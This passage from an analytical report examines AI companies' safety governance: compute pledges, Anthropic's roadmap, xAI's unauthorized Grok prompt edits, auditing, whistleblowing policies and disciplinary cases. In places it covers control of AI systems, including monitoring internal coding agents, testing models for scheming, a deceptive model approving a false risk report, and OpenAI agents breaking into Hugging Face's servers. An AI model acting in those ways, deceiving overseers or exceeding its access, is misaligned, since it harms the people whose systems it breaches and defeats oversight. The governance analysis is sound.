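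A defined base would have prevented later arguments about what the 20% was a share of. The schedule would have exposed any shortfall by October 2023, while Sutskever was still on the board. A named owner, preferably someone whose own projects didn't compete for the same chips, would have had to explain the shortfall, and outsiders could have checked the explanation against the published count. The count would also need to adjust for the type of chip. If an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, 1.25 million hours on old chips equal only about 420,000 on new ones.

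A fixed amount of computing time can be wasteful, since 25 researchers may not be able to use all of it in a given quarter. The company could let the team give back unused time in writing and reclaim it later. These terms would have made it clear that refusing a request broke a promise, and would have given Leike a number to cite when he complained, though they would not have given the team a right to sue.

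### What companies disclose

Anthropic has published one of the few recent figures on safety's share of compute. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that in a sample week in July 2026, safety received 6% of the computing power Anthropic devoted to AI research and development, and 12% of the computing power for research driven by AI itself. These figures cover only one week, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety.

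Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A 6% share for safety would be roughly $356 million. The true figure could be quite different, because the week may not have been typical and the two sources may define research differently.

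Anthropic's draft prospectus didn't disclose spending on safety research, and the company does not publish how it divides compute between training, research and customers. It does say that customers want more compute than it can supply, so safety teams compete for compute with paying users as well as other researchers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thinks the public filing downplays the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. A company has an obvious reason to do that in a document for investors, so the filing is weak evidence about its actual safety budget.

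Figures on staff are scarcer. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) puts Anthropic's workforce at about 5,300 and its personnel costs at $4.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but gives no separate figure for safety. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey asked companies how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Of the five companies that responded, only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI and Anthropic listed their teams instead. Outside analysts can't easily supply the missing figures. Epoch AI breaks down spending at Anthropic, Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, but has no category for safety.

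The institute also asked for the longest period that an outside evaluator had continuous access to a model before release. Two companies chose "more than two weeks", which on the survey's scale means three weeks at most. Evaluators' capacity can also limit testing. OpenAI told the institute that METR had not directly evaluated its GPT-5.5 model, partly because METR lacked capacity and partly because the two organizations were already working on a longer assessment.

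There seem to be no comparable public figures for how long companies' own staff spend testing a model. In *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of old safety targets, Anthropic warned that studying a new model's internal workings might take longer than the time available before its first release. It also said that the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use of a new model before staff finish auditing its behaviour.

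### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Those old targets come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the RSP has required Anthropic to publish since February 2026. The company sets target dates for safety projects and reports publicly on its progress. The October 19, 2026 version lists five current goals (Anthropic, 2026). One is to have a system by January 1, 2027 that can investigate some cyberattacks with little or no human involvement.

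The public Roadmap doesn't specify a budget, headcount or amount of compute for any goal. Anthropic redacts parts of it but gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so staff may know more than the public does. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic says that public deadlines help it coordinate many departments. It also says that the earlier RSP pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse.

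A company can reassign a security project's resources even after publishing a deadline. Anthropic planned to finish the first phase of a study of extreme security measures, including isolated networks, by May 15, 2026. Ten days before the deadline, it postponed the date to September 30 to use the resources for more general security improvements. In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the goal, although it had not focused on corresponding physical security "in favor of other work".

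Moving people from one safety project to another may have been sensible, and Anthropic disclosed the change and gave its reasons. But readers can't tell whether the security team was short of people because Anthropic staffed product work first. A published headcount for each goal would help them judge.

Anthropic finished another project early, an automated method of finding ways around its biological-weapons filters. The goal was to do at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the human contests. Where automation works this well, a testing team may need fewer people and more computing power, so a pledge that covers only staff would soon be out of date.

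Promises of results, like those in the Roadmap, are easier for outsiders to check than promises of compute. They suit projects with a fairly clear end. Nobody could have confidently promised that OpenAI would solve superintelligence alignment by a given date, so for research like that, a company can honestly promise little more than chips and people.

### Error budgets

Software companies already have a way to make a team's freedom to launch depend on its record. Google's reliability engineers developed the "error budget", which assumes that no online service works perfectly and that trying to make it perfect would stop all change. The company sets a target, such as 99.9% of requests answered correctly over 28 days, and the remaining 0.1% is the budget. The product team may launch new features until the budget is used up. Launches then stop, except for urgent fixes, and engineers work on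 reliability.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests in every 28-day period, so its budget is 10,000 failures. A faulty launch on day 3 causes 6,000 failures, another on day 12 causes 3,000, and a third on day 20 causes 2,500. The total of 11,500 exceeds the budget, so launches stop. On day 31 the first incident drops out of the 28-day window and the total falls to 5,500. Launches can then resume, with 4,500 failures left in the budget. Both sides had agreed on the budget beforehand, so nobody had to persuade the product team to stop launching on day 20. The product team also gains from careful testing, since every failure it avoids leaves more room for launches.

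The method works only for failures that are frequent, countable and individually tolerable. A theft of model weights or an AI-assisted biological attack is none of these, and no company could set an allowance for either. A clean record is also weak evidence that a rare event is unlikely. If every release carried the same independent risk of catastrophe, a company would need about 30,000 releases without one to be 95% confident that the risk per release was below 1 in 10,000.

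A company could count the smaller failures that might precede a disaster, such as overdue evaluations or hours when monitoring was down. It might allow each product group five days of overdue evaluations per quarter. If a group exceeds that, the company would block its next launch until the evaluations are complete. For some failures, such as copying model weights to an unapproved machine, the allowance should be zero.

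Counting smaller failures also has problems. Staff may treat the five days as an entitlement, much as the parents in Haifa treated the fine as a price. Teams would have a reason to hide failures, so the count has to come from automatic logs or from people who aren't pushing for the launch. Nobody knows how closely the number of overdue tests tracks the chance of a catastrophe, so a group could stay within its allowance while the danger grew.

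Two AI companies have given up training time over security problems. Fortune's *OpenAI* page reports that OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks in 2026 after a hack involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Neither account mentions a limit agreed in advance. Without one, whoever calls for the next pause will have to argue for it while a training run is held up.

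## How breaches are prevented, detected and reported

Even if a company agrees in advance when launches must stop, an engineer might launch anyway. To prevent that, the company can build the rule into its systems so that nobody can open a model's weights, change its instructions or release it without the required approval.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a public summary of its safety practices, describes three controls on its models. The company checks each user's permission individually, requires more than one proof of identity, and uses "two-party controls" so that no one can act alone.

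A second person's approval is more useful the more carefully that person checks the change. Suppose the company would forbid ten of every 10,000 changes. If reviewers catch nine of the ten, one gets through. If they approve nearly everything within a minute and catch only one, nine get through, and the extra step has prevented very little.

### xAI's unauthorised prompt changes

In 2025, staff at xAI twice broke company policy by editing the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation. Editing it takes seconds, requires no retraining and affects every user at once, so it gives a single employee unusual power over a model.

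In February, users found that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's founder, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, another co-founder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Babuschkin wrote in a post that the employee "thought it would help" (quoted in The Decoder, 2025, *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims*). If that is true, this was the kind of well-meant rule-breaking that Dahling et al. studied. xAI reversed the change after users reported it.

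The second change, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, did more damage. Someone altered the prompt for the version of Grok that answers users on X, Musk's social network, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the next night that the change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*. The person had circumvented the company's existing review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

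xAI did not disclose who made the May change or how, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out. Outsiders therefore can't tell which gap the person used. The table lists some common ways around a review and a control that would block each.

| Way around the review | Control that blocks it |
|---|---|
| Edit the live prompt directly | The live system accepts only prompts from the reviewed code store |
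| Use an administrator's right to skip approval | No administrator can skip it alone, and any emergency override alerts several people |
| Approve the change from a second account | Each person has one verified identity |
| Ask a friend to approve it unread | The system chooses the reviewer |

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). Only the checks would stop someone from making the same change again. The other two measures would help people notice it sooner, which xAI also needed because users had spotted the problem both times.

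Published prompts help outsiders only if they match the ones Grok currently uses. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until June 3, 2026, lists the last update to xAI's published prompts as December 2025. Either xAI had barely changed its prompts for five months or it had stopped publishing the changes. xAI still discloses more about its prompts than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, which publish no system prompts for their deployed models.

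### Signing off one exact version

Executives who approve a release need to know that the model they approve is the one staff tested. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had released the same version that went through the final safety evaluations. Google DeepMind answered that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and that its summary of the model's test results did not mention the changes.

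Changes made to a model after testing may well be harmless, but the test results then describe a slightly different model, and the team making a late change shouldn't decide whether it is minor. A company can remove this discretion by computing a digital fingerprint of the weights file when it tests the model and setting its servers to run only files with that fingerprint. Engineers then have to ask for approval again after even a small change to the weights.

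### Using models before their release

Staff often use a new model well before the public does, usually under looser rules. Anthropic, for example, has said it usually allows temporary internal use before staff finish auditing a model's behaviour. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) propose stricter rules. Most of them worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and one, Mikita Balesni, later raised safety proposals inside OpenAI.

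Under one proposal, a company would test a model for "scheming" (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend) before staff began using it. The results would help determine who got access and for what. Security researchers with clearance might have full access, while product and sales staff would have limited access or none. Permissions would narrow as models became more capable. Before getting access, staff would complete training and, like customers, accept terms of use.

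A dedicated board would make these decisions, and a separate team would keep it informed about what the model could do and how people were using it. Software would log each use, flag unusual patterns and lock out anyone who broke the rules. For example, an engineer might receive an eight-hour pass for one project. If the engineer used it to run the model on another project's code, the system would block the request and record the attempt.

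Restricting a model to, say, 30 people makes problems harder to detect, because only those people can notice it behaving strangely. Stix and colleagues propose partly offsetting this by giving everyone with access a written account of the model's capabilities, including the dangerous ones, so that they know what to look for.

In April 2025, AI companies were thought not to be monitoring internal use at all. OpenAI has since told the Future of Life Institute that it uses a model to monitor its internal coding agents. The monitoring model reads each agent's full history, including its reasoning, and alerts staff to actions that may break company policy. But OpenAI also said that outside testers finished their safety tests only after it had made the model they were testing widely available to its own staff. If those tests had found a serious danger, many employees would already have been exposed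 to it.

Approval steps, such as requiring a second approval before a code repository accepts any change, help guard against mistakes by AI agents as well as by people. Stix and colleagues suggest limiting the share of critical code that an AI system can write by itself, and requiring review and authorisation before the company uses that code. They also raise the possibility of giving each system its own identity and access rights, which would let investigators trace a change to the agent that made it.

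Two copies of the same model shouldn't count as two people, because they are likely to miss the same faults. Human reviewers can have too many changes to check carefully. An engineer who reviews ten changes in an eight-hour day has 48 minutes for each, but would have less than two and a half minutes if agents raised the number to 200. A company could reserve careful human review for changes to prompts, safety filters, monitoring and access rights, and let software check the rest.

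### Owners, records and internal audit

Access controls cannot make anyone carry out a duty. If an engineer forgets a safety test, the company needs a way to notice before the results are due.

A company can start with a register that names one person for each duty. For a biological-weapons evaluation due on December 10, for example, the register would list the person responsible, the deadline and a link to the results. If the link is missing on December 7, the system alerts that person and their manager, and if it is still missing on December 11, the system alerts whoever oversees the policy. The testing software should fill in the register itself where it can, since a busy engineer can mark a test as done without having run it properly.

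Automatic counts are especially useful for safeguards that should never be off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its Risk Report. A company that counts unfiltered chats and expects none should notice the problem within the first thousand. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the failure, but its size suggests that nobody was watching such a count, or that the count left these chats out.

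An internal auditor checks the records independently of the people who made them. Suppose an auditor reruns 20 of last quarter's 200 required tests, chosen at random. If ten of the 200 were faulty, the auditor has about a 66% chance of picking at least one. If only one was faulty, the chance is 10%. Sampling is therefore useful for finding sloppy habits, but it will probably miss a single concealed result, which a colleague is more likely to know about. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on involving internal auditors and found that few had written even this much into their frameworks.

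Anthropic has tried using AI for part of this work. The Next Web reports that the company gave a Claude model called Mythos 5 access to internal chat channels, documents and code, and had it review a Risk Report. A model can read far more of a company's records than a human auditor. But a Claude model is an awkward choice to review a report on the dangers of Anthropic's own models, because a deceptive model could approve a false report.

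### Outside compliance reviews

Companies' own accounts of their compliance are brief. The Future of Life Institute asked each company how fully it had implemented its safety framework. Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented", Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI chose "implementation in progress". The Institute also asked companies that chose "substantially implemented" to name what was missing, but Anthropic and Meta named nothing in their published answers.

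An outside reviewer could check such answers. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which examine whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks. A company that promised very little could easily pass a compliance review.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and METR (2026), which covers the Claude Opus 4.6 model, assess Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models could sabotage people's work. METR saw unredacted text for both. The reviews don't check compliance, and a reviewer might find a risk report convincing even if staff had missed a deadline or skipped an approval that the RSP requires.

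Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and sometimes told auditors about problems they had not shared with senior managers. They compare several types of reviewer. The four largest accounting firms know how to check compliance and handle secrets, but know little about advanced AI. Firms that evaluate AI models have the opposite strengths, and had never done a compliance review when the paper appeared in May 2025. Combining the two would fill the gaps, but it would cost more and make it less clear who was responsible for a mistake.

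Outside reviewers will probably want the company to hire them again, which gives them a reason to be lenient. A small evaluation firm might depend on one AI company for much of its income. Outside reviewers can also leak what they see. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020.

The depth of the review matters at least as much as the choice of reviewer. In the paper's most basic version, the reviewer looks only at documents such as published policies and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't have to delay any action until the result is known. In the most thorough version, the reviewer also examines internal reports and technical systems and interviews staff, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

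xAI's case shows why the difference is important. A reviewer who read xAI's procedures before May 14, 2025 could have confirmed that it had a review process for prompts. To find out that someone could get around it, the reviewer would have had to inspect the system or, better, watch an engineer try to change a prompt without approval.

### Why staff may hold back

Interviews are useful only if people speak openly, and Homewood and colleagues give several reasons why they might not. Staff may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or doubt that speaking up will change anything. If everyone gains when a model launches, a team may tacitly agree to keep quiet. Some may worry that talking to an outsider would breach their confidentiality agreements. A company's lawyers may also worry, because a review that uncovers a danger makes it harder for the company to claim later that it did not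 know about it.

Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for people who report problems and clear instructions on what staff may tell the reviewer. Anonymity is hard to provide in a small team. If three people ran a biological-weapons test and the reviewer reports a shortcut in the test, their manager can easily guess who talked. The reviewer could reduce this risk by interviewing everyone on the team for the same length of time and by looking for evidence of the shortcut in the test logs, which the reviewer could then cite instead of a person.

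The paper also proposes bonuses for compliance and penalties for noncompliance. These seem more likely to cause self-censorship than to reduce it, since an engineer who admits a lapse to the reviewer might lose the bonus. Paying people to report problems accurately, including their own, would fit the aim better.

### Anthropic's noncompliance policy

Staff can notice breaches between reviews, which happen about once a year. In the May 2025 version of its RSP, Anthropic promised to let staff anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of possible noncompliance. In December 2025 it published the policy that explains how. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders at AI companies, describes that version.

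Reports of suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who was then Jared Kaplan, one of the company's co-founders. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company that runs reporting systems. Reports about the RSO's own conduct went to Anthropic's president. The reporting policy covered only suspected RSP breaches. Separate, unpublished policies covered illegal conduct and other misconduct.

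Anthropic released a new version of its reporting policy to staff in February 2026 and later made it public. It told the Future of Life Institute that this version adds reporting channels, aligns the policy with RSP 3.0 and lets employees ask informally about a possible violation. Under RSP 3.4, staff can also take a report to an executive outside the RSO's chain of command, and complaints about the RSO go to at least one board member.

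An engineer who suspects that a Risk Report omits a required test result can first ask informally whether the RSP requires that result. If the answer isn't convincing, the engineer can make a formal report, by name or through the anonymous hotline. By default, the RSO investigates, and the case goes into the next quarterly update to the board.

The hotline also lets investigators write back without learning who the person reporting is, so they can follow up on vague tips. If someone reports only that "the December test was wrong", an investigator can ask which test and where to find the data. The institute gave Anthropic full marks for this feature and gave OpenAI, Google and Meta zero.

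The policy forbids retaliation, and the institute also gave it full marks for spelling out what that includes, a criterion that looks for examples such as demotion, harassment and termination. However, the institute found no commitment to keep checking for retaliation in the year after an investigation. A manager who wants revenge has reason to wait until fewer people are watching, and a poor performance review nine months later would be harder to connect to the report.

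### Where the policy could fail

An informal conversation does not trigger an investigation, which is partly why it appeals to people who want to ask a question without accusing anyone. But an engineer may leave believing that the company will now look into the matter, while the person who answered thinks the question is settled. Anthropic could prevent this by having that person ask whether the engineer wants to make a formal report. That person could also record the question without names, so that three similar questions in a month would suggest a problem even if nobody made a report.

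A more serious weakness is that the RSO, who investigates reports by default, also runs and interprets the policy. Suppose the RSO has decided that a certain test doesn't need a particular technique, and an engineer reports that leaving it out broke the RSP. Because the report is about the test and doesn't accuse the RSO of anything, the route for complaints about the RSO may not apply, and the RSO would then judge their own interpretation.

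The engineer could choose the other executive, but only if they know about that option and foresee the conflict. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 5 out of 10 for having an impartial person receive reports, compared with 8 for Google and 3 for OpenAI. Anthropic scored zero for a right to appeal the outcome, and zero for deadlines to acknowledge a report and tell the person who made it what happened. California law separately requires monthly updates on some reports.

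Quarterly board updates are too slow when a launch is close. If an engineer reports a skipped test on January 5 and the next update is on March 31, the company could release the model and earn almost three months of revenue from it before the board hears of the report. Requiring that any report about an upcoming release reach a board member within a day would fix this with little extra work.

Staff may also find it hard to tell which policy a breach falls under. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic lists cyberattacks among the risks covered by its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet California's requirements, but not among those with capability thresholds in the RSP. An engineer who learns that someone skipped a test of a model's hacking ability may therefore need to report it under a policy other than the RSP and through a different channel. Anthropic also runs an emergency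 alert system and a forum for safety suggestions. With a single intake point that sorts the reports, staff could raise a concern without first settling the legal question of which policy applies.

### How other companies compare

The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, and averaged the scores within five categories. The table gives the scores for the five highest-ranked companies. The other four scored 0.5 or less overall.

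| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection of people who report | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the reporting system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Anthropic's narrow lead comes entirely from the AI safety items, such as protection for reporting that the company deceived an outside evaluator. Without that category, OpenAI would lead with about 5.4, followed by Google with 4.8 and Anthropic with 4.6. OpenAI does better on investigations because it promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and give updates within 30.

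The scores also mix different sorts of evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies, so anyone can check the text. Google's and Meta's scores rely heavily on what the companies told the institute in a survey. A company gets zero for an item when the institute finds no information, so a low score may reflect secrecy as much as weak protection, and a prospective employee may struggle to tell the two apart.

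Meta is developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its own safety framework. Every report would ultimately go to an internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. As in Anthropic's arrangement with the RSO, some of the recipients also run the work that the reports are about.

Meta's treatment of a former executive may influence its staff more than any of these procedures. Sarah Wynn-Williams, once a director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a memoir critical of the company, *Careless People*. Meta argued that the book broke a non-disparagement agreement she had signed on leaving, and won an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting it or criticising the company. She faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her lawyer has since said he can't promote the book either. The Future of Life Institute concluded that this enforcement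 undermines Meta's reasonable scores, and gave the company zero on whether it exempts safety concerns from such agreements.

Engineers who read about her dispute with Meta learn how the company may treat them if they go public after an internal report fails. However, the dispute was not about an AI safety framework, and a current engineer who reports a skipped test internally is in a different position from hers.

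Staff who don't trust internal channels may go to the press. In July 2025, anonymous insiders at xAI gave Business Insider documents about a project in which the company had asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train Grok. Some employees worried about how xAI might use the recordings, and the consent form gave the company "perpetual" rights to them. xAI's public materials mention protection for staff who contact government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but that protection would not have covered this complaint.

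### Missing numbers

None of the nine companies publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them, although Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual figures on their reporting systems. AIWI notes that Anthropic informally shared some information about the use of its channel during a review with METR. Anthropic has also committed to monitoring how well the policy works and to having it reviewed internally and externally, but has not said what it measures.

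Two US figures from AIWI help explain why staff might hesitate to report a problem inside their company. In 2021, 75% of the people behind successful cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces securities law, had first reported internally. But people who had reported internally first accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases that the commission documented. If both figures described the same group, those who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who did not, but they describe different groups, so the true ratio could be quite different. Part of the gap is also unavoidable, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

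That makes anonymity valuable and a low number of reports hard to interpret. A company that received no reports last year may have followed its policy perfectly, or its staff may have been too frightened to use the hotline. The Future of Life Institute suggests distinguishing the two by asking staff in an anonymous survey whether they can raise safety concerns without fear. It counts 70% agreement as good practice. A company the size of Anthropic, which has about 5,300 employees, could meet that standard even if nearly 1,600 of them did not agree.

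## Discipline, dismissal and legal action

When a log or a colleague's report shows that an engineer broke a rule, the company has to decide how to respond. In its RSP, Anthropic promises "corrective action" after a substantiated report but doesn't say what that involves. The usual sanctions range from mild to severe. The table shows how they apply to an engineer who copies model weights to an unapproved machine, with worse circumstances in each row.

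| Sanction | When a company might use it | What the engineer loses | Physical force behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | The engineer made a mistake and reported it | Some standing | None |
| Loss of system access | The engineer skipped the approval to save time | The ability to do part of the job | None, apart from locked doors |
| Reassignment | The engineer did it again | A role, and perhaps future pay | None |
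| Dismissal | The engineer hid the copy from investigators | Salary, unvested equity and colleagues | A guard at the exit |
| Civil suit | The engineer took the copy to a rival | Damages, legal costs and use of the material | Court orders that the state enforces |
| Criminal referral | The engineer stole the weights to sell them | Possibly liberty | Arrest and prison |

Coercion in Etzioni's strict sense really begins with the civil suit. A judge can order a former employee to return files or stay off a project, and can jail someone who defies the order. The company loses control as the sanctions get harsher. It can impose the first four sanctions itself, but it needs a court for the fifth. For the sixth, it can only give prosecutors its evidence and let them decide.

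At-will employment lets a US employer dismiss someone for a first offence without trying lighter sanctions first. Lighter sanctions are still useful because they are easier to reverse than a dismissal, especially one that has been widely reported. For example, suspending an engineer's access protects the model weights while the company investigates, and the company can restore access if the engineer did nothing wrong.

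### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account, and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors told the jury that he took more than 500 files, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that a 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train large AI models. During the same period, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in China. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

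In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). In August, Judge Vince Chhabria left the trade-secret convictions in place but threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

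On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. The standard range was zero to six months, and the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. It argued that others would be sufficiently deterred because Ding would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company and might have to leave the United States. Chhabria said a sentence without prison was "hard to swallow", partly because of deterrence. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network.

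The fine is small compared with what a senior AI engineer can earn, so most of the deterrent comes from prison, the lost career and possible deportation. The process was also slow, with more than four years between the first upload and the sentence. Criminal law also helps enforce only some company rules. Prosecutors could charge Ding because he stole property, but faking a safety test is seldom a crime, so the harshest sanction available to the company for that is likely to be dismissal.

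### When the threat of dismissal is large enough

Economists describe deterrence with a simple comparison. A threat should stop a breach if

chance of being caught and punished × size of the penalty > gain from the breach

A hypothetical engineer has $2 million in unvested equity and could earn a $60,000 launch bonus by faking a test. Dismissal would cost the engineer that equity and perhaps $100,000 in salary while looking for another job. If the chance of dismissal is 5%, the expected loss is $105,000, so the engineer is better off running the test. The threat weakens quickly if the engineer has less to lose, as the table shows with other invented figures.

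| Engineer's situation | Loss if punished | Expected loss at 5% | Chance needed to outweigh $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other job offer | $2.1 million | $105,000 | 2.9% |
| A rival would replace $1.6 million of the equity | $500,000 | $25,000 | 12% |
| Only $200,000 is still unvested | $300,000 | $15,000 | 20% |
| The company only gives warnings, which cost $20,000 in later pay | $20,000 | $1,000 | None is high enough |

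The chance in the formula is the chance of being caught multiplied by the chance of being dismissed once caught. If the company detects half of all faked tests but dismisses only one in ten of the people it catches, the combined chance is 5%. Rerunning more tests raises the chance of being caught. The chance of dismissal depends on whether managers will dismiss an engineer they need for the next launch, and a harsher official penalty may make them less willing to enforce it. An official penalty of dismissal for every breach could therefore deter staff less than a smaller penalty that managers reliably impose.

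The formula also assumes that people decide by calculation, but research on ordinary office security suggests that other motives matter more. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot, 2019) combined the results of 95 papers on why employees follow information-security policies. Employees' attitudes, their personal ethics and their sense of what people around them expected were more closely related to compliance than the punishments or rewards they anticipated. This finding fits Tyler and Blader's surveys and has some of the same weaknesses, since much of the research relies on people's own reports of their behaviour or intentions.

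A second synthesis from the same year, by Trang and Brendel, looked only at deterrence. Sanctions had an overall effect on rule-breaking, but they predicted it better when the breach was malicious. They also worked better in cultures where people readily accept differences in power, so they may work less well in a Californian research lab. The finding about malice is probably more useful to an AI company. A credible threat of prosecution makes sense against someone planning to sell model weights. It will do much less to stop a tired tester from forgetting a step, or the researcher from copying weights overnight because the biological-weapons test seems urgent.

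### OpenAI's dismissals of October 1, 2026

The best-documented disciplinary case at an AI company involves three people who worked on safety at OpenAI: the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and the program manager Jasmine Wang. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

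Balesni was campaigning to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, because people can use it to spot misbehaving models. That summer he posted Greenblatt's proposal inside OpenAI, and in August he and others wrote a similar industry-wide one. He says he discussed the new proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

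On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, security staff called in several people, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the three researchers' Signal messages with him. Some of the three had set those chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI called each of the three to a separate 2 p.m. meeting and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to October 1.

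OpenAI has repeatedly described its grounds for dismissing the three but has not given details. It first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On October 9 it announced that its investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. In the full statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI denies that it has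 ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns and promises to stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

The three AI safety researchers fired by OpenAI say the company gave each of them a different reason. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. His post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), says the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, with "no details on what I said or did or when". He believes OpenAI really fired him because he had spent months warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

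Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. According to Associated Press (2026), the three fired researchers' open letter says he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He first called the firing a pretext. Later in October he said part of him hoped it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

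OpenAI told Wang it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she asked it to remove the access almost a year earlier. In September she mistakenly opened a sensitive email to the executive, and she says she reported this immediately and told nobody what was in it. An OpenAI spokeswoman then said the company didn't object to the access itself, which leaves it unclear what it did object to. The spokeswoman also said OpenAI had not approved Signal for work, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

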